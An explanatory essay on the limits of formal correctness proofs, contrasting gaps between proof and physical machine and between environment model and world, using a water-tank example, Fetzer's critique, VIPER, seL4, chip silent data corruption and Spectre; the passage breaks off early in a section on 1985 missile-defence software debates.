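# Two gaps in correctness claims about AI: from proof to machine, and from model to world

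## What a correctness proof compares, and two ways it can miss reality

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what its designers meant it to do. An engineer specifies in a formal language what the program must do, then proves that the program does it, usually with software that checks every step. A proof covers all inputs, while testing covers only some, so proof is attractive wherever a failure could kill people. Some researchers now want similar proofs for AI systems, so that a system controlling physical equipment would come with a guarantee about its effects.

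A correctness proof compares two formal descriptions, the program and a statement of what it must do. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, called their agreement relative consistency. To conclude anything about what will happen in the world, we need two more assumptions, one about the physical computer and one about its surroundings. Either can be false even if every line of the proof is right. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on how reliable each assumption is, and it is not obvious which is weaker.

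### What a program proof establishes

A *specification* is a formal statement of how a program's outputs must relate to its inputs. The usual way to prove that a program satisfies its specification goes back to C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which built on Robert Floyd's work with flowcharts. Hoare's statements have three parts: a condition that holds before the program runs, the program itself, and a condition that holds once it has stopped.

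Hoare's worked example divides one whole number, x, by another, y, using repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Hoare proved that, for any inputs, when the program stops, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The equation is true at the start because r is x and q is 0. Each pass keeps it true because r falls by y and y × q rises by y. The loop ends only when r is smaller than y.

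The theorem applies only when the program stops. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, so the theorem is still true but doesn't guarantee an answer. Hoare thought it better to prove this conditional kind of correctness and have the computer give a warning when it had to abandon a run.

The proof also relies on rules of arithmetic, and computer arithmetic differs slightly from ordinary arithmetic because it has a largest number. Hoare listed three things a computer might do when a result exceeds that number: give no result, give the largest number, or wrap round to zero. On a toy computer whose only numbers are 0 to 3, the sum 3 + 1 has no value under the first rule, equals 3 under the second and equals 0 under the third. A proof that uses one of these rules applies only to computers that follow it. The rules are part of the *machine model*, the formal description of how the computer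 executes a program. Any proof about the program depends on this model.

Hoare hoped that engineers would one day also prove the compiler (the software that translates a program into the computer's own instructions) and the circuits correct. Confidence in a program's results would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He clearly saw the first assumption, but he did not mention the second. He listed a crashed aeroplane and a world war among the possible consequences of programming error, but his theorems concern the values of variables, and a further argument has to connect those values to what happens to an aeroplane.

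### From outputs to effects

That further argument belongs to requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts from the observation that customers care about the world and hardly at all about the computer. A *requirement* is a statement of what must be true in the world once the system is running. In Jackson's example of a lift, the passengers want the car to come to their floor and stop there. The computer does not control the car directly. It can switch a motor on and off, and it receives a signal from a sensor at each floor. Jackson calls such events and states, which belong to both the computer and its surroundings, *shared phenomena*. A specification may mention only shared phenomena, whereas a requirement may mention anything in the surroundings.

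Facts about the lift connect what the computer does to where the car stops. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A computer that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch low, which is close enough. If the car coasted 12 inches, the same program would leave it almost four inches too high.

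A system's *environment model*, which many AI papers call a "world model", is the formal description of the part of the world that the system senses and acts on. Requirements engineers call the statements in it "domain knowledge" or "domain assumptions", terms that *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course handout, treats as synonyms. Both terms fit because designers rely on these statements as knowledge and sometimes learn later that they had only assumed them.

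With letters for the five descriptions, a complete argument has two conditions:

1. Program P, running on machine model M, satisfies specification S.
2. Specification S and environment model W together entail requirement R, in symbols W, S ⊢ R.

The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from the statements to the left of the sign, without any other facts about the surroundings. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes the same two conditions in plain words as the two halves of verification. The programmer is responsible for the first condition and the requirements engineer for the second. The requirements engineer gives S to the programmer.

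Pamela Zave and Jackson set out the second condition in full in 1997, in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. Zave recounts that they later worked with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter to condense the framework into a reference model, published in 2000. The 1997 version, quoted in Jureta's *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015), has five parts. The customer must have accepted R as expressing everything wanted. Somebody must have checked that each statement in W is true of the environment. S must be something a computer can carry out, so it may not constrain the environment, mention anything outside the shared phenomena, or refer to the future. There must be a proof of R from W and S, and another that W and S are consistent. Zave and Jackson described the checks on R and W as informal, so logic is used only in the two proofs.

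### A tank that must not overflow

*Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) already calls the water tank a classical example. Its controller picks a new flow rate at regular intervals, and never one that could fill the tank before the next choice. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) covers two connected tanks in the proof assistant Isabelle, with disturbances and sensor tolerances. A single tank with a shut-off valve is enough to show every part of the argument.

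The tank's rim is at 100 cm. A sensor measures the level, and a small computer can tell the inlet valve to close.

- R: the water level never exceeds 100 cm.
- S: once a second, take a reading. At the first reading of 90 cm or more, send the command to close, and go on sending it from then on.
- W: the tank starts empty. Each reading is within 1 cm of the true level. The level rises by at most 2 cm a second. The valve is fully shut one second after the first command and stays shut while the command lasts, and the level does not rise while the valve is shut.
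- M: comparisons come out right, memory keeps its contents, and the program's loop runs once every second and takes next to no time.

"Keep the level under 100 cm" would not work as a specification, because the computer has access only to readings of the level. "Close the valve one second before the reading reaches 90" would not work either, because it depends on a future reading.

The program P uses one memory cell, *shut*, which starts out false. On each pass it takes a reading, sets *shut* to true if the reading is 90 or more, and sends the command if *shut* is true. The first condition needs an argument like Hoare's. After every pass, *shut* is true exactly when some reading so far has been 90 or more. That holds at the start, when there have been no readings. Each pass preserves it, because a high reading makes the cell true and no instruction makes it false again. So the program sends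 the command when S requires it. The once-a-second timing in S comes from M, since Hoare's rules deal with the values of variables, not time.

For the second condition, write T for the 90 cm threshold, e for the sensor's largest error and r for the fastest rise. If no reading ever reaches T, the true level is below T + e = 91 at every reading and cannot gain more than 2 cm before the next one, so it stays below 93. Otherwise, consider the first reading that does reach T:

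- One second earlier the reading was below T, so the true level was below T + e = 91.
- In that second the water rose by at most r, so the level is now below T + e + r = 93.
- The valve takes one more second to close, and the level stays below T + e + 2r = 95.

After that the water stops rising. The requirement follows whenever T + e + 2r ≤ 100, and these numbers leave 5 cm to spare. Safety margins like this are common. *Bounding Errors Due to Switching Delays in Incrementally Stable Switched Systems* (2017) describes a tank whose level must stay between 1 and 10 even though its switch may react late. The paper bounds the deviation that the delay can cause at about 0.75, then narrows the controller's target range by that amount at each end.

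### Why the assumptions must be consistent

The second condition is worthless without Zave and Jackson's last demand, a proof that W and S do not contradict each other.

Suppose the tank has a leaky bypass pipe, and an engineer adds to W that the level always rises by at least half a centimetre a second. W still describes a possible tank, one whose computer never sends the command, and S is still a sensible instruction, but the two can't both hold. The rising water eventually produces a reading of 90, and S then requires the command. One second later, the level must be rising, by the new statement, and not rising, because the valve is shut.

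Classical logic allows anyone to derive any sentence from a contradiction in two steps. Let A be "the level is rising", which the contradiction makes both true and false, and let Q be any sentence. Since A is true, "A or Q" is true. Since A is also false, Q must be true. If Q is "the level never exceeds 100 cm", this proves the requirement. The same steps also prove "the level never exceeds 10 cm" and "the tank is full of milk". The real tank, with its leaking pipe, still overflows. Jureta points out that dropping the consistency condition would turn every inconsistent specification into a solution.

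A milder form of the problem is more likely in practice. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), uses the example of a traffic light that never shows green in both directions. That alone does not entail that cars never collide, but it roughly does once W also states that drivers obey the law and their cars work. The slides give three possible reasons why a proof of R fails: the requirement is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the designers have assumed too little about the environment. The third is by far the easiest to fix on paper, but every added assumption makes R easier to derive and leaves fewer real situations to which the result applies. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so everything can be proved and the result applies to no situation at all.

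A consistency proof rules out the extreme case by showing that some possible course of events fits both W and S, but it doesn't show that the actual course of events fits them.

### Two overflows and a valid proof

The computer causes the first overflow. Another job holds up its processor, and three control cycles in a row fail to run. The last reading before the hold-up was just under 90, with the true level just under 91. The next reading comes four seconds later instead of one. By then the water has risen by up to 8 cm, to 99, and it rises another 2 cm while the valve closes, reaching 101 cm and running over the rim. This is a *machine-model gap*, a difference between the machine model and what the physical computer does. In M the loop runs once a second, but on the physical computer four seconds passed between runs. The theorem that P on M satisfies S is still true, because it is only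 about M.

In the second overflow, the computer takes every reading on time and sends the command when it should, so S holds throughout. But somebody upstream has installed a stronger pump, and the water now rises at 5 cm a second. The same sum gives 90 + 1 + 2 × 5 = 101 cm. One line of W, the limit of 2 cm a second, is now false. This is a *world-model gap*, a difference between the environment model and what the real surroundings do. More work on the program, the compiler or the circuits would not reveal the new pump.

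A gap need not cause a failure. If the computer misses k cycles, the bound on the level becomes T + e + (2 + k)r. The 5 cm to spare are enough for two missed cycles (99 cm) or, if no cycles are missed, for an inflow of up to 4.5 cm a second. But both kinds of gap reduce the same margin. One missed cycle at the original inflow takes the level to 97 cm at worst, and an inflow of 3.5 cm a second with no missed cycles takes it to 98 cm. Together they can take it to 101.5 cm, causing an overflow that engineers would not have seen by testing each fault separately.

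The line between the two gaps depends on where we draw the boundary of the computer. In the tank example, the sensor and the valve belong to W, so a sensor that drifts by 10 cm creates a world-model gap. Jackson remarks that for someone writing the core of an operating system, the other programs on the same computer are already part of the environment. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, counts sensors and actuators as part of the machine early in a project and later narrows the machine to the software. Godfrey and colleagues treat the electricity supply as domain knowledge in their park turnstile example, but group it with hardware failures in their traffic light example. Anyone comparing how much damage the two gaps do has to decide first which gap such cases belong to.

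Jackson thought the assumption about the computer was safer than the one about the environment. In his view, a programmer can treat the computer as a formal system because its makers have taken great care to ensure that it behaves as the manual describes. Nobody has done the same for the environment, where an unlimited number of considerations may bear on any general statement and an unlimited number of exceptions may defeat it. The logician Jon Barwise had made a similar distinction between the two assumptions in 1989. Jackson bases his claim on engineering experience rather than a count of accidents, but the examples in this literature support it.

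Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The computer cannot detect that a driver wants to set off, but it can detect that the engine is speeding up. The designers assume that the engine speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator, and that someone presses the accelerator exactly when the driver wants to start. From these assumptions it follows that the computer should release the brake when the engine speeds up. But air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day the brake releases when nobody is pressing the accelerator. A designer could leave air conditioning out of W because it has no apparent connection with handbrakes.

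An environment model can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook imagines a door lock that depends on people remembering their passwords and keeping them secret. That assumption is fair in an office, but in a care home where residents forget and share their passwords, the same lock meets its specification exactly and keeps nobody out. The system itself may also change what W describes. Jackson stresses that W has to hold after installation, and a new system can change traffic patterns or human habits in ways that are very hard to predict. An attendant who used to glance at the tank every hour may stop once it has an automatic valve.

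Neither body of work covers both assumptions. Hoare's paper mentions the assumption about the electronics but not the one about the world. Zave and Jackson's five conditions include a check that W is true but no check that M is true, because their subject stops before programming.

### When the requirement is wrong

Now suppose that M and W are accurate in every detail. The tank fills, a reading reaches 90, the valve shuts, and the program keeps sending the command to close, as S requires. The village that draws its water from the tank empties it within days. R held throughout, because the level never exceeded 100 cm, but nobody had written down that the villagers also needed the tank never to run dry.

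This is a *requirement error*, meaning that the written requirement fails to capture what people wanted. It is neither of the two gaps, because those arise when M or W is a false description, and R states a wish, not a description. A controller that closed the valve on the first morning and never opened it would also have satisfied R.

To separate the two kinds of mistake, Easterbrook asks whether a system's designers discovered all the relevant requirements, and whether they discovered all the relevant properties of its surroundings. He thinks that a computer could in principle check both formal conditions, given precise enough descriptions, but that these two questions always call for judgement, and that reasonable people may answer them differently. The questions also call for different enquiries. Better measurements of the inflow would not have helped the villagers, and talking to the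 villagers would not have revealed the new pump.

Correcting the requirement nevertheless means that the proof needs more assumptions about the environment. To prove that the tank never overflows, the designers needed only an upper limit on how fast the water rises. To prove that it never runs dry either, they must have the program reopen the valve, and W must also include an upper limit on how fast the village draws water and an assumption that the supply can keep up. A dry summer, or a fire brigade filling its engines, would make these new assumptions false, though neither would have affected the proof of the old requirement.

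## From a proved program to a physical machine

The water tank's first overflow happened because its computer missed three control cycles, even though the proof about its program was valid. In 1988 James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, argued that no proof could rule out this kind of failure. Many computer scientists reacted angrily. The more careful among them accepted that a physical computer can behave differently from its model, but disputed how much this matters. The answer depends on how often it happens and whether anyone notices.

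### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer's article, *Program verification* (1988), accuses the field of trading on an ambiguity in the word "program". Tenney, in *Philosophical Interests in Program Verification*, lists the four meanings that Fetzer separated: an algorithm, which is an abstract method of calculation; an encoding of an algorithm in some notation; an encoding that a compiler can translate; and an encoding that a compiler can translate and a machine can run. Algorithms and bare encodings belong to abstract machines, and Fetzer accepted that proofs about those can be conclusive. Programs that compile and run belong to physical machines. From there the argument goes step by step:

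1. A valid deduction guarantees its conclusion because the conclusion contains no information that the premises lack.
2. People lay down the rules of an abstract machine, so a proof about an algorithm can start from premises that are true by definition.
3. A running program is a cause. Together with the circuits that hold it, it makes currents flow and valves close.
4. Only experience can teach anyone what a physical cause will do, and experience does not give certainty.
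5. A proof about a running program therefore needs a premise that nobody has proved, namely that this particular device follows the rules of the abstract machine.

Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* quotes Fetzer's own summary, in which computers are "complex causal systems" that allow "only inconclusive relative verifications". A verification is relative in this sense if it depends on an assumption about the device. For the tank, the assumption is that the computer behaves as M describes.

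The argument has one trivial exception, which is a specification that permits every possible behaviour. Logic alone proves that any device satisfies it. But a useful specification excludes some behaviour, such as an open valve after a reading of 90, and a physical device can always do what the specification excludes.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare had. Each side could have cited Hoare's 1969 paper. It includes the claim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, that pure deduction can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing a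 program. The remark about the reliability of the electronics comes a few pages later.

In the same reply, Fetzer denied having called verification useless and said that people should not pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. Paulson answers in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that this objection applies only to someone who would give up testing altogether. Paulson points out that physicists also prove theorems about models and use them to predict eclipses.

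Neither answer refutes the fifth step. But that step applies equally to bridges and dams, which engineers build with confidence. Fetzer showed that a proof about a program always needs an assumption about the device, but he didn't show that the assumption is likely to be false.

### How small is the gap at a logic gate?

William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young addressed this point in their reply, which Barwise quotes. They granted that physical logic gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts. But they argued that if a computer is described down to its gates, the remaining gap is small enough to make Fetzer's objection inconsequential. Denying any relation between a physical AND gate and its Boolean function, they said, would mean denying that mathematical models of reality can be useful at all. They thought the purpose of verification was to make highly accurate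 predictions, and they did not ask for certainty.

An AND gate has two input wires and one output wire. Its Boolean function gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The physical gate has only voltages, so its designers have to decide which voltages count as which digit. Suppose the supply is 1 volt, and anything below 0.3 volts counts as 0 and anything above 0.7 as 1. Suppose also that every gate outputs either at most 0.1 volts or at least 0.9. A signal that leaves one gate at 0.9 volts and loses 0.1 arrives at the next at 0.8, which still counts as a 1. If that gate is an AND gate and its other input is also 1, it outputs at least 0.9 volts again. Each gate therefore removes small disturbances before they can add up, which is why the Boolean function predicts the physical gate so well. It stops predicting the gate when a disturbance pushes a voltage into the range between 0.3 and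 0.7, or when the gate has a defect.

These failures have to be extremely rare. A chip with a billion gates, each operating a billion times a second, performs 10¹⁸ gate operations a second. If one operation in 10¹⁸ failed, the chip would average one error a second.

A single error can also be enough to do harm. Donald Good, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, had explained why a year earlier in *Predicting Computer Behavior* (1988). He wrote that digital systems have no continuity, so changing one bit can change everything that follows. The tank's computer stores its threshold of 90 cm as the binary number 1011010. If the last digit flips, the threshold becomes 91 and the tank is still safe. If the second digit flips, the threshold becomes 122, and the water overflows the rim at 100 before reaching it. Other engineers rely on continuity when they add a safety factor, since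 a beam that is slightly too thin is only slightly too weak. Good observed that people who build digital systems don't have this protection.

The small-gap reply is right that a gate's Boolean function is an excellent model of the gate. Whether that model is good enough for a whole computer depends on error rates, which neither side gave in 1989.

### Moving the assumption down

Few proofs about programs start from logic gates. Hoare's proofs start from source code, the text that a programmer writes, which a computer does not run directly. Several layers lie between the source code and the transistors, and researchers have learned to prove something about most of them.

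| Layer | What a proof at this layer shows | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program text satisfies its specification | The compiler translates the text faithfully |
| Compiled code | The machine instructions do what the text requires | The processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes |
| Instruction set | The circuit design carries out each instruction as described | Every gate computes its Boolean function, and in time |
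| Circuit | An arrangement of transistors computes each gate's function | Transistors and wires have the electrical properties in the model |
| Physics | Nothing; only measurement is possible | The chip stays as it was when someone measured it |

If any device that fits the gate description also fits the instruction set, and any device that fits the instruction set runs the compiled code correctly, then any device that fits the gate description satisfies the top-level specification. Each of these proofs relates one description to another, so adding more of them cannot establish that a particular chip fits the gate description, which is a claim about a physical object.

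Proving the lower layers correct is still worth doing, because an assumption about gates is easier to test than an assumption about a compiler. A compiler is a huge, intricate program, and testing can examine only a little of what it may do. Gates are a few kinds of simple part that every program on every such chip uses, and a factory can test them continually. Each proof also removes a class of mistakes. By 1988 Good could cite proofs covering much of the stack for small systems: a microprocessor about as complex as the PDP-11 minicomputer, from gates to machine language; a simple operating system kernel in 750 words of machine language; and a small subset of the programming language Gypsy.

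The descriptions themselves can contain mistakes. To verify a C compiler, somebody first has to write down formally what every C program means. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* warns that such a specification can be so long that it resembles a long program, which programmers know will have bugs.

A modern example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among the other programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. They stated that they had assumed the correctness of the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the startup code, the cache handling and the hardware. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein proved that the compiled kernel matches the C, so nobody had to trust the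 compiler any more. Their proof relies instead on a formal description of the processor's instructions.

The tests that the developers still run are a fair guide to what they do not take as proved. Klein told Paulson that they test code that the proof assumes is correct, and configurations of the kernel that the proof does not cover. They also test verified code, to confirm that its interface is what they intended and to measure its speed and timing, and they test the kernel together with the libraries that people run on it.

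Even the instruction set of an ordinary commercial processor is a less reliable basis for a proof than it looks. Carpenter (2017), in *Machine models under formal methods*, complained that suppliers of secure operating systems verify their code against instruction sets that often rest on microcode, a hidden layer of smaller instructions that nobody developed with formal methods. Some processors load new microcode each time they start, so the machine can change after the proof is finished. Many chipsets also contain a management engine, a separate small computer that can read and write the main memory. A typical proof assumes that memory changes only when the program writes to it. If a management engine wrote 122 over the tank's threshold, the proof would no longer guarantee how the tank's program behaves. Carpenter argued that formal methods need a good model of the machine, not that people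 should stop using them.

### What Cohn proved about VIPER

The VIPER microprocessor, a British chip, went on sale in the late 1980s with a proof as its selling point. W. J. Cullyer, C. Pygott and J. Kershaw designed it at a Ministry of Defence laboratory for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plant control. They kept it simple so that proofs about it would be feasible. It had few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped when it detected an error. They also published the design. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, carried out the proofs. Cohn (1989) explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* what had been proved, because the advertising had claimed more.

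The designers described VIPER at four levels. The top level specifies how each instruction changes the memory and the visible registers, which are small storage locations inside the processor. It leaves out what happens when an operator resets the chip, or when the chip stops waiting for a faulty memory. The next level, the "major-state" model, breaks each instruction into a sequence of events. The "block" model shows the chip's units, such as the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them. The last level is the circuit of logic gates.

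Cohn proved that the major-state model agrees with the top level, but the proof doesn't check the processor's arithmetic. Both descriptions use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never evaluates it, so the theorem would hold whatever the unit computed. For the block model, where arithmetic does matter, Cohn worked out what every instruction does, assuming that nobody resets the chip partway through and that it never times out. The remaining task, comparing the results with the top level, was still unfinished in 1989 for practical reasons. To Cohn's knowledge, nobody had proved anything at or near the level of gates, although Pygott had checked the gates with a clever kind of simulation. Promotional material nevertheless advertised a "proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. Another brochure said that the gate-level design had such a proof, and Cohn wrote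 that this could be called a false claim.

The work also showed that a gap between machine and model can come from a mistake in the model when nothing is wrong with the machine. Cohn found minor mistakes in the top-level specification and in the major-state model. The manufactured chips had neither, apparently because the factory had worked from different documents, so correcting the mistakes made the models more accurate without changing the chips. Cohn also introduced an error. The designers had supplied part of the block model as a drawing, and Cohn swapped the names of two lines when translating it into logic. The proof went ahead and produced plausible results about a processor that nobody had designed, until Cohn happened to notice the swap, rather late.

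The proofs about the block model ran to several million elementary steps, far too many for a person to read, so their correctness depended on a program running on another physical computer. Cohn suggested agreeing on a standard format for proofs so that a different laboratory could check them with its own software. An error would then go unnoticed only if it occurred in both places.

Cohn disclaimed any expertise in reliability but guessed that proofs at this level of abstraction contributed relatively little to the safety of real systems. Cohn described the whole assessment as cautious, not pessimistic. Fetzer praised the paper as sensitive to the issues, and Paulson, who has no patience with Fetzer, also thinks well of it. They can agree on it because Cohn stated what was proved at each level and what was assumed, and did not argue about whether verification is possible.

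### What a machine model has to include

VIPER's top-level model left out resets and time-outs, so no proof against it could show that the chip resets safely. A model can be accurate in everything it describes and still leave out an event that causes harm. Good had therefore argued that a model can show that a computer will not cause harm only if it describes every observable part of the computer's state, every observable step, and when each step happens.

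Good wrote such a model as a function M(s, t, n). It starts the computer in state s at time t, runs it for n steps, and gives a list of states, each with its time:

- If the computer halts in state s, or if n = 0, the list is just (s, t).
- Otherwise the list is (s, t) followed by M(cycle(s), t + ticks(s), n − 1), where cycle(s) is the next state and ticks(s) is how long the step takes.

A toy computer with five bits of state, observed at seven moments, has 2³⁵ possible histories, or more than 34 billion. The condition is demanding, but Good thought anything less was unsafe. A single bit outside the model could send the wrong signal, or the right signal at the wrong time.

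Proofs in Hoare's style leave out what happens during a run. Good illustrates why this matters with a radiation machine that had killed a patient. A proof that the program switches the beam off when it finishes would not rule out harm to the patient during the run.

Hoare's division program subtracts once for each unit of the quotient, so dividing 17 by 5 takes three subtractions and dividing 17 by 1 takes seventeen. Someone who timed the program precisely enough could work out the quotient without seeing the output. If the quotient were a secret, it would leak this way even though Hoare's theorem would still be true.

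No programmer can work with a description of every bit at every moment, so Good allowed simpler models. These may leave out anything that cannot be observed from outside, but they must accurately describe everything that can. The designer therefore has to be certain what can be observed from outside, and for about two decades the makers of fast processors were wrong about this.

Modern processors save time by guessing. When a program reaches a check whose result is not ready yet, the processor predicts the result and carries on, and if the guess turns out wrong it throws the work away. In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Paul Kocher and colleagues showed how to steal data from the discarded work:

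1. A program checks that a position lies inside a table before reading the table there. The attacker supplies valid positions many times, until the processor reliably predicts that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies a position beyond the end of the table. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads ahead, picking up a secret number, say 83.
3. Still running ahead, it uses the secret to choose an entry in a second table, and entry 83 moves into the cache, a small fast memory.
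4. The check fails. The processor discards its results, and the registers look as though it had never read the secret.
5. The attacker times how long each entry of the second table takes to load. Entry 83 arrives fastest.

Spectre violates every part of Good's condition. The usual description of an instruction set leaves out the contents of the cache, the steps the processor performs and then discards, and how long each instruction takes. Under that description, a proof that the program never reads beyond its table is correct. Every chip works as its makers designed it, but the model is incomplete for all of them. The seL4 proofs that one program cannot read another's secrets also leave out leaks through timing.

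Timing also matters for programs that hold no secrets. Good noted that builders of real-time systems add up the times of individual instructions to show that a program will finish soon enough. With a cache, the same instruction may take a few clock cycles or a few hundred, depending on what ran before it. The tank's machine model assumes that each pass of the loop takes almost no time, and on a fast modern processor the manual alone is not enough to justify that assumption.

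### How often chips compute wrongly

Some chips also fail to match their gate description. The most troublesome errors are silent ones, where the chip produces a wrong result without warning.

In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google traced unexplained failures in production software to individual processor cores, the units within a chip that run programs. They found a few faulty cores for every several thousand machines. One core made encryption mistakes that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data, so the fault appeared only when another core decrypted the data into gibberish. In the same year, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta reported in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* that they had run a library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors. One core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to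 the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, but got 1.1 to the power 52 right. The software used the result as a file size, so it treated the files as empty and lost them. In 2023, Shaobu Wang and colleagues reported that 3.61 in every 10,000 processors caused silent errors, based on a study of more than a million processors at Alibaba.

Those were general-purpose processors, but neural networks run mostly on accelerators, chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report on training a large language model, describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 accelerators. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and the engineers attributed six stops to silent data corruption, or about one for every 400 years of operation by a single chip. The true rate must be at least as high, because the count includes only errors that stopped the run and that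 the engineers traced to their cause.

*How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025) reports silent faults in about one device in a thousand. This is the share of devices that have a fault, whereas the figure from the training run is how often an error interrupts work. If one device in a thousand is faulty, a single accelerator has a 99.9% chance of being sound, but someone who trains on 16,000 should expect about 16 faulty ones, unless tests have already removed them.

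*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), by Jeffrey Ma and colleagues, compared the same training computations on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service as faulty. The runs were exactly repeatable, so any difference had to come from the hardware. Most errors changed the intermediate results only slightly, but some models still ended up with different weights (the numbers that a network learns), and sometimes the training error suddenly jumped. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so a small error can persist long after it occurs. When a finished model is answering requests, an error in one calculation affects the answer in progress, while an error in the stored weights affects every answer until someone reloads them.

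These rates are low for a controller on a single chip, but they are far above zero, and they come from chips that had passed their manufacturers' tests.

### Why the machine can be made to fit its model

Engineers have effective ways to reduce this gap because people design computers, make them in large numbers and can test them as often as they like.

Fetzer described a program as a causal model of the machine, much like a scientific theory, which has to change when it doesn't fit the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the abstract program instead sets the standard for the device. For example, when a core computes 1.1 to the power 53 as 0, engineers take the core out of service rather than revise arithmetic, and the model is again true of every remaining core. Spectre revealed a feature of the design, so the model had to change, but faulty parts are much more common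 than discoveries of that kind.

Engineers can run several copies of a computer to guard against faults in any one of them. VIPER stopped when it detected an error so that another VIPER running alongside it could take over. Another arrangement has three computers vote. If each gives a wrong result with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3p² − 2p³. With p at one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. But if all three share a design error that appears with probability c, their errors are not independent, and the vote fails at least that often however many copies are added. Voting is therefore useful against physical defects that differ between copies, while proof is useful against errors in the design they share.

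Error-correcting codes apply the same idea to memory with far fewer extra bits. Storing every bit three times for a majority vote would add 128 bits to every 64 bits of data, while a common scheme adds only 8 check bits. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. When one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it and the memory flips it back. When two bits flip, the memory detects the error but cannot correct it. Such a code would have corrected the flipped bit that changed the tank's threshold from 90 to 122. But it protects data only from errors that occur after the data reaches memory. If a faulty arithmetic unit produces a wrong sum, the memory computes check bits that match the wrong sum, which is one reason errors in processor cores go undetected.

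The usual way to catch errors in a calculation is to repeat it. Repeating it on the same core catches temporary faults, such as a bit flipped by a stray particle, but misses permanent defects, as Google's encryption example shows. The second run should therefore use another core. The two results must also be exactly comparable, which takes extra care with neural networks because rounding can differ between runs when the order of the additions changes.

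Testing many chips at once makes it practical to show that errors are very rare. If a set of identical chips runs for N hours in total without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N per hour. To show that errors occur less than once in a million hours, one chip would have to run without an error for more than 340 years, while ten thousand chips would need under two weeks.

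Testing every input can take far too long, though. Good calculated that checking a 32-bit adder on every pair of numbers, at ten million additions a second, would take more than 58,000 years. A million adders could split the pairs and finish in about three weeks. This would be good evidence that the design is right, but it would show little about any one adder, since each would have tried only a millionth of the pairs. Good therefore recommended testing small components exhaustively and using mathematics to work out how they behave when connected. Chips also wear out, and Google found that some cores go bad long after installation, so operators of large fleets have to keep testing the machines they already use.

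If three computers at the tank voted on when to close the valve, two would outvote one whose threshold had changed to 122. But if all three used the same processor design, and the same busy job delayed the loop on each, they would agree and all close the valve late. To find that fault before it occurred at the tank, the designers would need a machine model that includes timing, as Good required.

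## From an environment model to the world: the 1985 arguments about missile defence software

Voting, error-correcting codes and factory tests can keep the tank's computer behaving as its model describes, but they could not have revealed the stronger pump, which would have required evidence about the computer's surroundings. In 1985 Brian Cantwell Smith and the software engineer David Parnas, both with the same American missile defence project in mind, argued separately that a proof could not supply such evidence.

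The Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", grew out of a March 1983 speech by President Reagan, who wanted to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Satellites and ground stations would detect an attack, track every missile, tell warheads from decoys and shoot the warheads down. Computers would have to do most of this, since a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. A Defense Department study estimated that the software would need up to ten million lines of code. Nobody could test it in a real nuclear war, so some computer scientists hoped mathematical proofs would help make it trustworthy.

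### The Moon over Thule

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war, starts with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report. International tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The Moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signals reflected from it. Smith took the story from a 1972 book that cites newspaper reports of the time.

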